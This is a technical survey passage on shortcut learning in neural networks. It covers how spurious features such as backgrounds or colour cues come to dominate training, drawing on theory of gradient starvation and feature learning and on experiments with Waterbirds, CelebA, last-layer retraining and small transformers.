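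In the linear model the mistake is temporary. With gradient flow on half the mean squared error, the majority margin reaches 90 per cent of its final value at time 0.6, and the minority margin becomes positive at about time 2.9. The weights end at (1, 0), which gives the cue no weight. Training removes the cue because the model can't fit the minority examples while it relies on x₂.

Regularisation can make the mistake permanent, because using the larger input takes smaller weights. If the loss is the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of squared weights, the final minority margin is proportional to 0.76 − 2.6λ. If λ is above about 0.29, the model remains wrong on every minority example, however long it trains.

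### Predictive features and available ones

The core input in this example predicts the label better, but the spurious input affects the first gradient step more because it is larger. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls how well a feature indicates the label its predictivity, and how easily a model can extract it its availability. Its experiments vary the two independently and show that a network can rely more on an available feature than on a more predictive one. On natural images, standard vision networks relied on non-core features more than their predictivity justified.

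The same work derives a shortcut bias for a ReLU network with one hidden layer but not for a linear model. This is compatible with the linear example if "bias" means reliance that remains after training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) classifies the analysis of availability as based on the NTK. If that is correct, the bias comes from the nonlinearity of a fixed kernel and can arise without the kernel changing.

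A feature's availability depends on its simplicity as well as its size. In Bombari and Mondelli's theory, a spurious feature is simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as with a background that looks much the same from one picture to the next. When they reduced the few dominant patterns in the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs, a regression model relied less on the background, even after they corrected their measure for the background's overall size.

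Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, show how availability and predictivity combine at the start of training. For a wide two-layer network, the early contributions to the output grow in proportion to

core: (size of core feature)² × (share of all examples in the class)

spurious: (size of spurious feature)² × (share in the class with the cue − share outside the class with the cue).

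With two classes of equal size and the numbers from the linear example, these are 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and 4 × (0.475 − 0.025) = 1.8. The spurious contribution is 3.6 times as large, the same ratio as after the linear model's first step.

Majority and minority examples therefore get different outputs within the first few epochs, so one can separate the groups without knowing which images contain the cue. When Yang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on coloured digits, its output depended almost entirely on colour up to the second epoch. Their method, SPARE, clusters these early outputs and then samples the smaller clusters more often during training.

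They also prove that a network can continue to make little use of a core feature, even when it predicts the label better than the spurious one. Each feature has a noise-to-signal ratio, which is its variation divided by its size. Once the early, nearly linear phase has converged, the core feature's contribution on majority examples is at most about √2 times the spurious ratio divided by the core ratio. If the spurious ratio is 0.1 and the core ratio is 1, the limit is 0.14, compared with a target output of 1. Both proofs cover a period when the network still behaves almost like a linear model, so they explain early reliance on spurious features without substantial feature learning.

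### When the cue outlasts training

Bombari and Mondelli measure lasting reliance by replacing the core part of an input with an unrelated one and keeping the spurious part. For example, they put a truck in front of the blue background from an image of a boat. If the output still tends to match the label "boat", the model is using the background.

They prove that linear regression with enough data and no regularisation shows no such reliance on average. As regularisation increases, reliance rises from zero, then eventually falls because the outputs shrink. Under certain conditions on the data, the amount of regularisation that gives the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where reliance is still rising. Tuning a model on data with the same correlation therefore tends to select one that uses the cue, because the cue helps on such data.

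Very wide models with random features rely on the cue even without explicit regularisation. Bombari and Mondelli prove that such a model makes nearly the same predictions as a linear regression with regularisation of about

(number of inputs ÷ number of examples) × (nonlinear part of the activation ÷ linear part).

In the experiment with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, this was about 0.05 for the tanh activation, and the model relied on the cue. For an activation much closer to linear, it was about 0.005, and the model barely relied on the cue. Without regularisation, a fully trained two-layer network also relied on the cue, both on coloured digits and on boats and trucks. Random features reproduce this pattern, so the network's lasting reliance on the cue is not evidence that feature learning caused it.

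*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Within NTK theory, it finds that shortcuts correspond to patterns with large eigenvalues and contribute more to the output than other features, even after training converges. The effect can remain when the margin is controlled, so a preference for large margins isn't the only cause.

Training with the logistic loss can also lead a classifier to neglect the core feature. Each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is its margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of zero but only 0.01 at a margin of 4.6. Once the cue gives majority examples a large margin, they contribute little to learning the core feature. Pezeshki and colleagues analysed this effect, known as gradient starvation, in 2021, and Bombari and Mondelli also count it among the NTK-based explanations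 of simplicity bias.

Minority examples can counteract the starvation. With the margins from the linear example, each minority example has a factor of 0.93, so five of them contribute about five times as much to the gradient as 95 majority examples, and their contribution reduces the model's reliance on the cue. But a model with enough parameters can fit them by memorising them instead.

### Larger models and memorised exceptions

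Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested whether larger models are more likely to rely on spurious features. They gave minority examples extra weight in the loss so that every group counted equally. Models of all sizes had high worst-group error without this reweighting. With it, small models did reasonably well, but models large enough to fit every training example did much worse.

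| Data | Features | Small model: worst-group error (%) | Large models: worst-group error (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CelebA, blond hair | trained | 25.6 | over 60 |
| Waterbirds | fixed | 26.6 | 42.4 at best |
| Synthetic | fixed | 28.5 | about 55 |

Average error, by contrast, fell as models grew. The large models fitted the minority examples in training but failed on new ones, which suggests they used the cue for most examples and memorised the exceptions.

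In the synthetic data, a model that relies on the spurious feature can have fewer examples to memorise. The data contain 3,000 examples, 10 per cent of them in the minority groups, and the core feature is much noisier than the spurious one. Because of this noise, the best rule based only on the core feature would misclassify 476 examples, or about 16 per cent. A rule based on the spurious feature would misclassify only the 300 minority examples. A model that tends to memorise as few examples as possible will therefore learn the spurious rule.

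If the groups were equal in size, the spurious rule would leave 1,500 exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models no longer did worse in that case. When they discarded majority examples until the groups were balanced, a large model trained on the remaining data, less than 5 per cent of the total, had about the same average and worst-group error as a small model trained on all of it.

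The Waterbirds models used a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18 followed by a layer of random features, and training adjusted only the output weights. Larger models can therefore have higher worst-group error without further feature learning. In the CelebA experiment, training also changed the networks' features, and worst-group error rose more. But the two experiments also differ in data and architecture, so they don't show that feature learning caused the larger rise.

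### Rich and lazy training on the same photographs

George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, compared the regimes directly. They replaced the network's output f with

f₀ + α(f − f₀),

where f₀ is its output at the start, and divided the learning rate by α². Subtracting f₀ ensures that changing α doesn't also change the initial output. With α = 1 this is ordinary training, and with α = 100 the network is nearly linear in its weights. A third run, with α = 0.5, encouraged more feature learning than usual.

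In the first experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained to recognise blond hair in 20,000 CelebA photographs. In this collection, 24 per cent of the women are blond but only 2 per cent of the men, so gender is a spurious feature. The second experiment used Waterbirds and started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. In each experiment, all three runs started from the same weights.

George and colleagues compared the runs at the same accuracy on examples that agreed with the cue, because feature learning generally speeds up training and a comparison after the same number of steps would favour it. Early in training, the linearised network was more accurate on examples where the cue failed and did better on balanced test images. Later the three runs converged, though on Waterbirds the runs with feature learning finished slightly ahead.

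A small change to the linear example shows how feature learning can strengthen an early preference. Each weight becomes half the square of a trainable parameter, much as in a theoretical model by George and colleagues. A weight then grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which is a simple form of feature learning. If both weights start at 0.001, the core weight is only about 0.013 when the spurious weight reaches 0.1. If the parameters' gradients stayed fixed at their initial values, the core weight would be about 0.06 at the same point.

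The same preference can be useful. When George and colleagues gave 15 per cent of CIFAR-10's training images random labels, the network with feature learning spent more of its training on the correctly labelled images before it began to memorise the mislabelled ones, and its best test loss was lower than that of the network without feature learning. A mislabelled image and a landbird on water are both exceptions to a strong pattern, so feature learning helps when the exceptions are errors but hurts when they contain information the network needs for new data.

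These experiments are the most direct evidence on the question. But George and colleagues combined the groups where the cue fails into one score, which can hide a lower score on the worst group. On Waterbirds, the linearised run also started with features learned on ImageNet, so it shows what happens when a network stops learning features rather than when it has never learned any.

### When feature learning makes the harm last

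The runs on CelebA and Waterbirds converged, but the harm lasted when Nam and colleagues encoded the labels in ten pixels. In that experiment, full training did worse than training only the last layer. One likely reason is that the pixels matched the label in every training example, so nothing penalised a network for relying on them, but CelebA and Waterbirds both include minority examples where the spurious feature doesn't match the label.

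A theorem about networks that do learn features supports the same conclusion. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study inputs with d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two coordinates differ and −1 when they match. The third coordinate is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a small fraction q of examples.

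The network starts learning the spurious feature earlier because that feature correlates directly with the label. The average of y times x₃ is 1 − 2q, or 0.8 if q is 0.1. The averages of yx₁ and yx₂ are both zero, so at first the network has no linear pattern to learn from either core coordinate. A hidden unit can use them only once its weights on both have begun to line up.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that in a two-layer ReLU network, a unit's weight on the spurious feature quickly takes the same sign as its output weight and then grows exponentially. The majority examples soon have large margins, which slows further learning and keeps the core feature weak. This is gradient starvation in a network whose features change. As d grows, majority accuracy approaches 100 per cent and minority accuracy approaches zero, even with enough data to learn the core rule if the spurious feature were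 absent.

The proof requires the minority fraction to shrink faster than 1/log d, so exceptions become extremely rare in large problems. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the fraction stays constant, the network eventually learns the core rule too, but doesn't forget the spurious one.

The theorem doesn't compare this network with a lazy one. The label rule is essentially the four-cluster problem from Shi and colleagues' theory, where methods with fixed features need on the order of d² examples to do much better than guessing. The basic amount of data in LaBonte and Muthukumar's setting is only d times a power of log d. A lazy network given that much data would probably also depend on x₃ and fail to learn the core rule. Feature learning makes the spurious feature dominant in this network, but the outcome may be no worse than a lazy network's.

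### When feature learning reduces reliance

If the core feature is too complex for a fixed kernel, feature learning may be the only way to stop relying on weaker patterns. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) varies the training regime for networks that judge whether two symbols are the same or different. Rich networks learned the relation itself, while lazy networks relied on statistical differences between "same" and "different" examples. These differences aren't spurious, since they can work on new symbols given enough data, but the number of training symbols lazy networks need may grow as the square of the input dimension.

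Rich networks may also discard inputs that lazy ones keep. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), networks learned an XOR task from training data that left out one region of the inputs. Only the rich networks generalised to that region. They ignored irrelevant inputs, while the lazy networks projected every input at random into the hidden layer. But an irrelevant input has no correlation with the label, so it is easier to learn to ignore than a background that predicts the label correctly 95 per cent of the time.

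*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two optimisers, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, on a three-layer network that learns from Boolean inputs with a simple spurious function and a core function. At similar training loss, the network trained with Adam had higher test accuracy, and its hidden layer contained more information about the core function and less about the spurious one. The paper attributes these differences to richer feature learning. But Adam also changes the relative size of the steps for different weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of richer feature learning. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) has the same problem, because a larger learning rate can affect much more than how far the features move.

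On real photographs, the trend depends on the dataset. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that for many models trained on CelebA, gender became harder to predict from the hidden representation during training. On Waterbirds, the predictability of the background showed no consistent trend.

Feature learning can strengthen a cue early in training and later help a network to replace it. Which effect lasts seems to depend on how many exceptions to the cue the training set contains, whether the network can memorise them, and how much data it needs to learn the core feature.

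### How much data it takes to abandon a shortcut

Marty and colleagues use a compression account to predict when a network should make that change. It should use a complex core rule once there is enough data that the rule's better predictions save more bits than its longer description adds.

The account also predicts that too much data can make a network less robust. Suppose a colour shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90 per cent of the time, and a rule based on a digit's shape takes 1,000 bits and is right 95 per cent of the time. A third rule takes 5,000 bits and makes no errors in training, but it relies on hidden watermarks that don't predict the digit in other data. Correcting errors takes about 0.47 bits per example for the colour rule and 0.29 for the shape rule. The rule with the shortest total description is therefore the colour rule up to about 4,900 examples, the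 shape rule from there to about 14,000, and the watermark rule beyond that.

To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5, using images with a coloured digit and a watermark. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to shape in one version of the task and from shape to watermarks in the other. They switched away from colour sooner when it was less reliable, and to watermarks later when there were more watermark patterns. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, using both cues for a period.

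The main experiments don't vary the training regime, so they can't show whether feature learning causes the switch. But the theory could help test this, because it measures a rule's description length by how much data a particular learner needs to pick it up. A lazy network would need more data than a rich one to learn a complex shape, but perhaps about the same amount to learn a colour. If so, the theory implies that the lazy network should keep using the colour shortcut until the training set is much larger.

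One could test this by training networks at several values of α on increasing amounts of data and measuring worst-group accuracy after convergence. Intermediate values matter because *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) notes that moderate feature learning often generalises better than either extreme. Repeating the runs with progressively fewer minority examples would show whether the early harm that George and colleagues observed becomes permanent when few or none remain.

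## Do networks that rely on a spurious feature still learn the real one?

Low worst-group accuracy can occur because feature learning failed and the network never learned the core feature. It can also occur in a network that did learn the core feature, if the output layer gives that feature too little weight.

Suppose the label y and the background a are each +1 or −1, and a network's last hidden layer contains the core feature h₁ = y and the spurious feature h₂ = 2a. With output weights of 0.2 and 0.4, the margin is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 when the background matches the label and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 when it doesn't, so the network gets every minority example wrong. Refitting the output weights on data in which the background and the label are unrelated gives weights of 1 and 0, which classify every example correctly. If the hidden layer contained only h₂, no output weight could do better than guessing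 on such data. Refitting the output layer therefore helps distinguish a network that hasn't learned the core feature from one that has learned it but relies too heavily on the spurious one.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into a method called deep feature reweighting.

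1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Discard its output layer and keep every other layer fixed.
3. From a held-out set, take all the examples in the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others.
4. Fit a new output layer to these examples by logistic regression, with an ℓ₁ penalty that drops features it doesn't need.

They repeated the last two steps ten times and averaged the resulting weights. The table compares the method with group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group. In the two text datasets, the spurious features are negation words (MultiNLI) and mentions of demographic groups such as women or Muslims (CivilComments).

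| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary (%) | Worst group, retrained (%) | Worst group, group DRO (%) | Average, ordinary (%) | Average, retrained (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Average accuracy fell because the spurious feature helps on data with the usual mix of groups. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, while retraining needs labels only for the held-out set. But retraining fits weights to the held-out set, which group DRO uses only for tuning.

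The hidden layers didn't change, so the gains must have come from reweighting features that ordinary training had left in place. Another test on Waterbirds supports this. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions in which the background matched the bird in 50, 95 or 100 per cent of the images. Their worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 91.9, 73.8 and 38.4 per cent. All three scored about 94 per cent when the test backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, so even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds could recognise the birds.

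Methods for making networks more robust also seem to work mainly through the output layer. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, ordinary training on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8 per cent and group DRO gave 90.6. With retrained output layers, the scores were 91.1 and 90.0. Across the study's six datasets, no robustness method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points when both had retrained output layers.

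### Where the core feature came from

These networks started from pretrained weights, so they may have learned to recognise birds before they saw any Waterbirds images. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* tested this by fitting a new output layer to a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.2 per cent, compared with 92.9 for the same network after further training on Waterbirds. The scores were 94.0 and 94.3 for ConvNeXt, a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same kinds of bird.

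On Waterbirds, then, training mostly had to preserve a core feature that already existed. Last-layer retraining shows that the feature survived, but it is weak evidence about whether a network would learn it when the background is misleading. Training had a larger effect on the other image datasets, where it improved every model's score after last-layer retraining. On CelebA, the best score was 88.3 per cent without training on the dataset and 92.2 per cent with it.

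Architecture and pretraining mattered much more than the choice of robustness method. Across 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, those with higher ordinary accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining, which reached 97.2 per cent on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive on Waterbirds.

Regularisation affected the features less than the usual scores suggest. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about five points below the best setting, but the highest afterwards. Weight decay improved how the output layer used the features without improving the features themselves.

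Networks trained from scratch are a better test of whether the core feature forms. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which was the spurious feature, and the bottom half showed other digits, clothing, or cars and trucks. When the top half always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. But a new output layer could distinguish the other digits and the clothing with high accuracy.

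It couldn't do this for cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. But when the top half was wrong in 1 per cent of training images, a new output layer recovered nearly all the accuracy of a network trained on the cars and trucks alone. So a few exceptions can be enough for a network to learn the core feature, even if its output layer still gives more weight to the shortcut.

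### What retraining can't recover

Du's images of digits joined to photographs show how a network can learn only part of the core feature. One digit appeared only with cars and cats, and another only with trucks and dogs. The network could therefore use the photograph only to tell vehicles from animals, and use the digit to tell cars from trucks and cats from dogs.

Du tested the network on every combination of digit and photograph. It distinguished vehicles from animals 96.8 per cent of the time but chose the exact class only 49.2 per cent of the time, as expected if it used the digit to choose among the vehicles or among the animals. Retraining the last layer raised exact accuracy to 68.1 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent for a network trained on photographs alone. The original network had learned to tell vehicles from animals, which it could not do from the digits, but had learned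 much less about the finer differences that the digits already indicated.

The same limit appears in ordinary image networks. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classifies it by shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0 per cent by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures, but training the whole network on such images had given 81.4 per cent. A strong preference for shape seems to require different hidden features as well as different output weights.

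*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that retraining the last layer on medical data could improve worst-group accuracy but left the model susceptible to spurious correlations. The output layer learns to ignore a cue only if the balanced retraining set breaks that cue's link with the label, and even then the hidden layers still contain the cue.

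### Blocking the simple feature

A network may fail to learn a complex feature because a simpler one has already removed most of the training error. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested this by preventing a network from using the directions that earlier networks had relied on. Each image joined a 0 to a car or a 1 to a truck, so either half alone determined the label.

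The method trains a series of networks, each from new random weights. After each one, it computes the singular value decomposition of every weight matrix W, which breaks the matrix into separate input and output directions, each pair with its own strength. It stores the three strongest input directions of each matrix as columns of a matrix V. These are also the leading eigenvectors of the neural feature matrix WᵀW. When the next network trains, its gradient G for that layer becomes

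G(I − VVᵀ),

which has no component along the stored directions. For example, if the stored direction is (1, 0) and one row of the gradient is (0.8, 0.1), the row becomes (0, 0.1). Yunis also removed these directions from the weights.

In a small fully connected network, the first-layer directions stored after the first round were digit detectors. In the early rounds, swapping the digits in the test images gave an error of nearly 100 per cent, and swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs gave an error above 60 per cent. The architecture, images and labels were the same in every round, so the earlier networks could have learned something about the photographs but didn't.

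The projection blocked so much of the digit that the network had to use the photograph, but the network did not use both halves well, and its error on ordinary validation images rose. The evidence that the hidden layers contained more information about the photographs is weak. A linear classifier trained on the hidden layers told cars from trucks 65.1 per cent of the time for five early networks and 69.3 per cent for five late ones, with an uncertainty of 3.9 points on the second figure.

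The method didn't help much in larger networks either. Yunis trained groups of ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and used their combined features to classify CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy was 30.4 per cent with the projection and 29.8 per cent for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Yunis suspects the projected networks found the same features in a rearranged form. Penalising similarity between the networks' hidden representations raised accuracy to 35.7 per cent, but a comparable penalty didn't help in language models.

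### When the minority drives learning

Minority examples, where the shortcut fails, can push a network towards the core feature without any such intervention. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) calls one proposed mechanism shortcut saturation. As in gradient starvation, the gradients from the majority examples shrink once the shortcut fits them. The minority examples, which the network still gets wrong, then have more influence on what it learns.

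They trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers, each from 0 to 19, was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even, and it gave the right answer for a chosen share of the 16,384 training sequences. The test set contained only sequences where the shortcut was wrong, so a network that relied on it would score zero. Chou and Hoang counted a network as generalising if it reached 100 per cent on this set at any check during 15,000 epochs. The table shows how many of 30 networks did so. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which positions in a sequence to read.)

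| Transformer | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One layer, one head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

A more reliable shortcut thus helped two-layer networks learn the true rule but kept one-layer networks relying on the shortcut. Chou and Hoang suggest that a second layer gives the network room to learn the true rule while the first still computes the shortcut. However, the effect of depth reversed when the task used remainders after division by 3. One-layer networks then generalised in up to 50 per cent of runs, and two-layer networks in at most 27 per cent. With numbers from 0 to 10, all ten networks with two layers and two heads generalised even when the shortcut was uninformative, so balanced data doesn't always prevent generalisation.

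At the end of training with a 90 per cent shortcut, the gradient from minority examples was 8.8 times as large as that from an equal number of majority examples in the simplest network, and 16.8 times as large in the network with two layers and two heads. The training set has nine times as many majority examples, so the minority's total gradient would be about as large as the majority's in the simplest network and about 1.9 times as large in the other.

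Suppose a network uses only the shortcut, with a margin of m on majority examples and −m on minority ones. Under the logistic loss, the majority's total pull towards a stronger shortcut is 0.9/(1 + eᵐ), and the minority's total pull against it is 0.1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). These balance when eᵐ = 9, at which point each minority example contributes nine times as much as each majority example. The ratio of 8.8 in the trapped network is therefore close to the value expected when the shortcut has stopped growing, and it doesn't mean that the minority dominates training.

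Both groups also pull towards the true rule. In this calculation, the minority's share of that pull rises from 10 to 50 per cent as the shortcut saturates, but the total pull falls from 0.5 to 0.18. With balanced data, where the shortcut is uninformative, the total would stay at 0.5 until the network learned something else. Saturation can therefore explain why the minority has more relative influence, but in this simple model it doesn't explain why balanced data should do worse.

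The higher ratio of 16.8 isn't conclusive, because Chou and Hoang measured it after most of those networks had already generalised. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and suggest that the change inside the network may itself have reduced the majority's gradient.

Another possible explanation is that the shortcut teaches the network part of the true rule, since both require knowing which numbers are odd. An informative shortcut gives the network an early training signal for learning this, much as the term x₁ makes x₁x₂ easier to learn in a staircase function. Chou and Hoang's measurements fit this explanation. In networks with two layers and two heads, a measure of how well a head's output separated odd from even numbers was already 0.80, out of a possible 0.867, when reliance on the largest number peaked. With balanced data, it was only 0.29 at the corresponding point.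 Testing a shortcut that shares nothing with the rule, such as whether the first number is above 9, would help distinguish this explanation from saturation.

Minority examples can also lose their influence if the network memorises them. According to Chou and Hoang, *Uncovering memorization effect in the presence of spurious correlations* (You and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's fit to atypical minority examples to a small subset of its neurons. If a few neurons can store these examples, the network can fit the whole training set without learning the core feature, as the large models in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments seem to have done. Memorisation would also make the training set a poor choice for retraining the last layer, because that layer could use the memorised answers. Kirichenko and colleagues did find that held-out data worked significantly better for this.

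### A delay that resembles grokking

The two-layer transformers that generalised reached nearly perfect accuracy on majority examples within the first 100 epochs, while their accuracy on sequences where the shortcut failed fell towards zero. Accuracy on these sequences began to recover after a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs, abruptly in some networks and gradually in others.

Chou and Hoang treat this delayed learning as related to grokking but distinct from it. Power and colleagues' transformer had almost no misclassified training examples left to drive its late change. In the saturation account, the network still misclassifies the minority training examples during the delay, so ordinary training error can drive the change.

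Weight decay also had a different effect here than in modular addition, where it usually helps a network reach a general solution and stay there. When Chou and Hoang raised weight decay from 0.1 to 0.4 with a 90 per cent shortcut, 21 of the 30 networks with two layers and two heads still reached perfect test accuracy, but 15 of those 21 later went back to relying on the shortcut.

Tracking accuracy on the minority training examples separately would show how closely this resembles grokking. If that accuracy rose together with accuracy on new minority sequences, the network would have been slow to learn the rule. If it reached 100 per cent much earlier, the network would have memorised the exceptions first, and the later improvement on new sequences would be much closer to grokking.
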